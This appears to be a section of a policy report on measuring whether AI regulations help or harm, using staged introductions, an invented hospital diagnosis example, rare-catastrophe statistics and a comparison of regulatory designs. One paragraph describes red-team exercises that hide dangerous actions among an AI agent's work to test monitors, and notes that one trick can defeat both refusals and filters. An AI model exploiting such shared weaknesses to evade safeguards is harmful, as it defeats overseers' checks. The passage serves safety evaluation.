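Suppose missed diagnoses fall from 100 to 85 at hospitals that start following the requirement in 2027, and from 100 to 90 at hospitals that will not start until 2028. Something other than the requirement, such as better scanners, probably accounts for a fall of 10, so the requirement prevented about five missed diagnoses, not 15.

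Hospitals already covered by a requirement make a poor comparison group for hospitals covered later. *Certificates without Electrons?* (2026) explains this problem in a study of AI's demand for electricity. If a requirement prevents 10 injuries in its first year and 20 in its second, and it covers one group of hospitals from 2027 and another from 2028, then in 2028 injuries fall by a further 10 in the early group and by 10 in the late group. The difference between the two falls is zero, although the requirement is working in both groups.

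The groups being compared must also be similar. Organisations that choose to comply early are probably more careful than the rest, so the regulator should set the order, ideally at random. The EU's AI Act will cover stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, eight months before those in regulated products, such as medical devices, but these groups are too different for a comparison to reveal much.

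A regulator can test an existing requirement by relaxing it in stages. *When Less Is More* (2026) describes a company that had told employees to make 200 queries to an AI assistant and later cut the target to 100, one branch at a time. The researchers first checked that employees and AI use were similar in the branches that switched and those that never did.

When a rule requires a model to have a certain property, an experiment may be a quicker way to tell whether the rule does harm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes tests of a model's answers from trials that randomly assign people to use AI and measure the effect on their behaviour, performance or wellbeing. A hospital could randomly assign half its doctors a model that meets the rule and the other half one that does not, then compare their patients' outcomes.

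Introducing a requirement in stages leaves some people unprotected for longer. This delay is hard to justify if regulators already know the requirement works, but much easier to justify if they do not know whether it helps or does harm.

### An invented example: a readable model for diagnosis

Suppose a hospital uses AI to check 10,000 patients, of whom 200 are ill. Its opaque model finds 184 of them and misses 16. Staff catch a quarter of those misses, leaving 12 patients undiagnosed. A new rule requires a readable model, which finds 176 and misses 24.

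If staff still catch only a quarter of the misses, 18 patients go undiagnosed, six more than before. The rule breaks even only if explanations help staff catch enough of the misses to bring the number back to 12:

share staff must catch = 1 − (patients left undiagnosed with the opaque model ÷ patients the readable model misses)

That is 1 − 12 ÷ 24, or half. Staff would have to become twice as good at catching the model's misses, and the experiments on explanations give little reason to expect so large an improvement. But the answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

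| Assumption changed | Share of the readable model's misses staff must catch |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| The readable model finds 182 patients | 33% |
| The readable model finds 184 patients, as many as the opaque one | 25% |
| Staff catch none of the opaque model's misses | 33% |
| Staff catch half of the opaque model's misses | 67% |
| A hidden fault in the opaque model leaves five more patients undiagnosed | 29% |

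If the model works from a table of test results, the readable version may be just as accurate, in which case any improvement by staff is a gain. The hidden fault resembles the asthma pattern in the pneumonia project. If engineers can find such a fault only by reading the model, the rule could save patients even if explanations do little to help staff.

Staff might also use explanations badly. If they caught 12 of the 24 misses but wrongly dismissed four of the 176 correct findings, 16 patients would go undiagnosed and the rule would do harm.

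False alarms belong in the calculation too. Suppose staff still catch only a quarter of the misses, but explanations help them spare 100 healthy patients a needless follow-up test. The rule then leads to six more missed diagnoses in exchange for those 100 avoided tests. It does more harm than good if a missed diagnosis is more than about 17 times as bad as a needless test, as it would be for most serious illnesses.

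One hospital could not tell from its own records whether the rule did harm, because a rise from 12 undiagnosed patients one year to 18 the next could easily be due to chance. To detect that difference 80 per cent of the time, researchers would need about 1,200 ill patients under each model, which means 60,000 patients in each group. They would also have to follow up patients whom both the model and the staff had cleared. Only a comparison across many hospitals could do this, so regulators need to plan it before the rule takes effect.

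### When the harm is too rare to count

Counting fails altogether for disasters that have never happened. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986, which helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. If the chance of disaster on each flight is p, the chance of n safe flights in a row is:

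(1 − p)ⁿ

Even if one flight in ten ended in disaster, nine safe flights in a row would happen 39 per cent of the time. The record was therefore weak evidence that the shuttle was safe.

The effects of a requirement are even harder to measure in frontier AI. Suppose ten developers each have a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a safety rule would halve that chance. Over ten years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe is about 90 per cent without the rule and 95 per cent with it, so a decade without one would be little evidence that the rule worked. Introducing the rule in stages would not help, because there are few developers to compare and a catastrophe could hurt everyone.

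Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so they can provide evidence earlier. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum) cites the US Federal Aviation Administration, which lets anyone anonymously report dangerous behaviour or impairment by pilots, and suggests a central, compulsory reporting system for AI incidents. But the number of reports depends on how willing people are to make them, and near misses may have different causes from catastrophes.

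Exercises avoid the reporting problem because the organisers know what they planted. If they hide 20 dangerous actions among an AI agent's ordinary work and the monitoring team finds 15, the team has missed a quarter. But testing each safeguard separately can be misleading. Suppose a model's refusals and a separate filter each fail against one attack in ten. If the failures are unrelated, one attack in 100 gets through, but if the same trick defeats both, as many as one in ten could. The exercise should therefore test the whole system under conditions as close as possible to real use.

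Independent testers can check whether a developer has interpreted its results too favourably, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report. They need access to the system and freedom to publish what they find. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) compares evaluators who work closely with AI companies to credit rating agencies, which had an incentive to give good ratings because the banks paid them.

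This evidence can show whether staff spend their time on work that catches nothing and whether a safeguard fails when people attack it, which would be a good reason to fix the safeguard. It cannot show how much a rule reduces the chance of catastrophe.

### Which designs reduce the harm?

The table applies the five routes to harm to seven ways of designing a requirement. The entries are judgements based on the incentives each design creates, and few have direct evidence from AI.

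| Design | Harm it may reduce | Harm it may worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome targets | Lost accuracy, diverted effort | Defensive practice, reluctance to report |
| Required management processes | Lost accuracy | Diverted effort, false assurance |
| Fixed technical rules | Defensive practice | Lost accuracy, false assurance |
| Safe harbours | Defensive practice | False assurance, diverted effort |
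| Expiry dates | Diverted effort, lost accuracy | Defensive practice, if the law becomes unpredictable |
| Protection for honest reporting | Reluctance to look or report | Diverted effort, if trivial reports pile up |
| Duties scaled to risk | Diverted effort, defensive practice | False assurance, reluctance to look |

**Outcome targets** limit the harm itself and let firms choose how to meet the limit. A hospital in the example above could keep the opaque model if its patients did better with it. But it could also improve its figures by turning away patients who are hard to diagnose, or by recording fewer mistakes.

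Small samples make such targets unreliable. A model that errs in 6 per cent of cases has about a 44 per cent chance of passing a test that allows five errors in 100 cases. If the test allows 50 errors in 1,000 cases, the chance falls to about 10 per cent.

A provider can sometimes meet a requirement with several targets by mixing systems that each fail it. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) proved in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* that a regulator that sees only a system's results cannot both keep out every provider that fails a requirement and admit every provider that meets it if a mixture of failing systems can pass. Suppose a rule demands 80 per cent accuracy for both men and women. One model scores 95 per cent for men and 70 per cent for women, and another scores the reverse. Both fail, but a provider that assigns each person to one of them with equal probability scores 82.5 per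 cent for each group and passes.

A regulator can block such mixtures with a stricter rule, but it will then reject some providers that comply. Whether it should adopt the rule depends on what harm the mixtures do. A mixture serves both groups at the required average rate, so it is a loophole only if people have a right to something more, such as treatment that doesn't depend on a lottery.

Coglianese and Crum call **required management processes** "leashes". A firm must identify its own risks, plan how to deal with them, check the results and update the plan, while regulators or outside auditors check its work. Coglianese and Crum argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for a regulator to specify the right precautions in advance.

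There is some evidence for this approach outside AI. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) tested it using laws in fourteen US states that required firms to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals. Coglianese and Crum report that toxic air pollution fell in states with such laws, and that foodborne illness fell after food companies had to adopt safety plans. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* used differences in when states adopted pollution prevention programmes, and also found strong evidence that these programmes can affect pollution.

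Those firms could measure their pollution, but an AI developer may not know whom its product has hurt. Coglianese and Crum also warn that, unless someone audits them, firms may just "go through the motions," as the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case did.

OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard that also consists of processes, is a closer parallel to ISO/IEC 42001. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examines workplaces certified to it. The certification company BSI reports that injuries and illnesses fell by 20 per cent at firms that adopted the standard. Bureau Veritas, another certifier, adds that the standard attracted workplaces that were already safer. A certificate may therefore be useful information for a buyer, but part of the difference in safety between certified and uncertified firms would exist without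 certification. Both companies have a commercial interest in how people read the study.

**Fixed technical rules** state exactly what a firm must do, so they are easy to check and give firms less reason to add precautions out of fear. The fall in chloroform suggests that binding rules can work well against a problem regulators understand. But fixed rules apply even where they make things worse, such as when they require adversarial testing of a scanner that nobody is likely to attack.

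Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on using race in a model, which could stop developers from finding and correcting a bias the model picked up from postcodes. But they accept narrow rules where the right response is clear, such as requiring a chatbot to offer a crisis line to someone who asks how to harm themselves.

**Safe harbours**, like those proposed in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont, could encourage a firm to release a useful product that it would otherwise withhold for fear of lawsuits. But they also give the firm less reason to fix dangers that the conditions for protection do not mention. Doctors responded more to a change in the standard of care than to caps on damages, so a safe harbour's conditions will probably affect firms' behaviour more than the size of its protection, and firms will produce paperwork if that is mostly what the conditions require.

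**Expiry dates** force someone to decide whether a rule is worth keeping. They might have ended the four-hour antibiotic target sooner. The case for them rests mostly on reasoning rather than evidence, and a useful rule could lapse because legislators were busy or an industry lobbied against it. A firm may also put off an expensive safety improvement if it expects the rule to disappear. An expiry date is most useful when the regulator has arranged to have evidence of the rule's effects by then, for example from a staged introduction.

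**Protection for honest reporting** addresses the legal risk of putting safety concerns in writing. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later be used against them in court. They would require developers to document risks, let courts compare one developer's records with another's, and protect whistleblowers. Compulsory records make it harder to avoid writing a danger down, but developers still have a motive not to look for it.

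Anonymous reporting reduces a firm's motive to hide dangers, and so would a rule that a firm's own prompt report cannot count against it. The rule should protect only the report, so that an injured person can still sue over the firm's conduct using other evidence. Otherwise, a firm could escape responsibility for a danger by reporting it.

**Duties scaled to risk** concentrate effort where it can prevent the most harm. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied workplace inspections that a federal agency had partly allocated at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 per cent reduction. The agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a statistical model predicted the greatest benefit. Inspecting the workplaces with the most expected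 injuries would have worked nearly as well.

That method relied on years of injury records, which AI regulators lack. Many proposals instead set thresholds based on a model's cost or the computing power used to train it. Casper and colleagues accept that these measures are poor guides to danger, but defend them for light duties such as registering a model, where a mistake means only unnecessary paperwork. When duties are heavier, a firm has a reason to keep its product nominally below the threshold, or to avoid tests that might push it above.

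### Do these warnings serve firms that want no rules?

Companies that dislike regulation can easily use the argument that safety rules can backfire. Casper and colleagues describe a "deny and delay" strategy, in which industries facing rules on tobacco, acid rain and climate change insisted that the evidence did not yet justify action. They see a similar danger in calls for "evidence-based" AI policy. Transformer, a news site on AI policy, observed in 2024 that many people making such calls doubted AI's catastrophic risks and opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed.

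Yew and Judge also cite statements by the companies themselves. In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI evaluation was a young science and that this was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In 2021, Google told the European Commission that techniques for protecting privacy could make it hard to show compliance with the AI Act's proposed rules on data. Yew and Judge argue only that companies can also use the techniques to shape or avoid regulation, not that the techniques fail to protect anyone.

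*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to these suspicions. It analysed 2,664 comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as business comments of the same length. Trade associations, which usually represent businesses, cited about 1.7 times as many sources as businesses did. Businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own work.

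A regulator should be wary when a company demands strong evidence for a rule but offers little for its claim that the rule would do harm. But counting citations does not show whether a comment is right, and a company may know about a real problem that no one has published.

A self-interested argument can still be correct, so it is fair to apply the same test to having no requirement. Someone who opposes a rule should name the harm that would continue without it, estimate its size, and say who would bear it. Coglianese and Crum ask the same of people who worry about AI, since its mistakes matter only in comparison with those of the people and systems it replaces.

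Casper and colleagues argue that weak evidence can justify delaying limits on what developers may do, but is a reason to introduce rules that produce evidence, such as compulsory risk assessments and incident reports. They call the burden of some extra registration paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the possible harm from AI. That seems fair for one short form, but forms accumulate, so rules that produce evidence need balancing measures too.

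Whether a requirement does harm depends heavily on what would happen without it. In the invented hospital, if staff still catch a quarter of the misses, the readable model leaves six more patients undiagnosed than the good opaque model it replaced. But suppose that without the rule, other hospitals would buy a cheap opaque model that finds only 160 of the 200 ill patients. Their staff would catch 10 of the 40 misses, leaving 30 patients undiagnosed. Under the rule they would use the readable model and leave 18 undiagnosed, which is 12 fewer. If all the hospitals are the same size, the rule does more good than harm once more than a third of them would otherwise have bought the cheap model.
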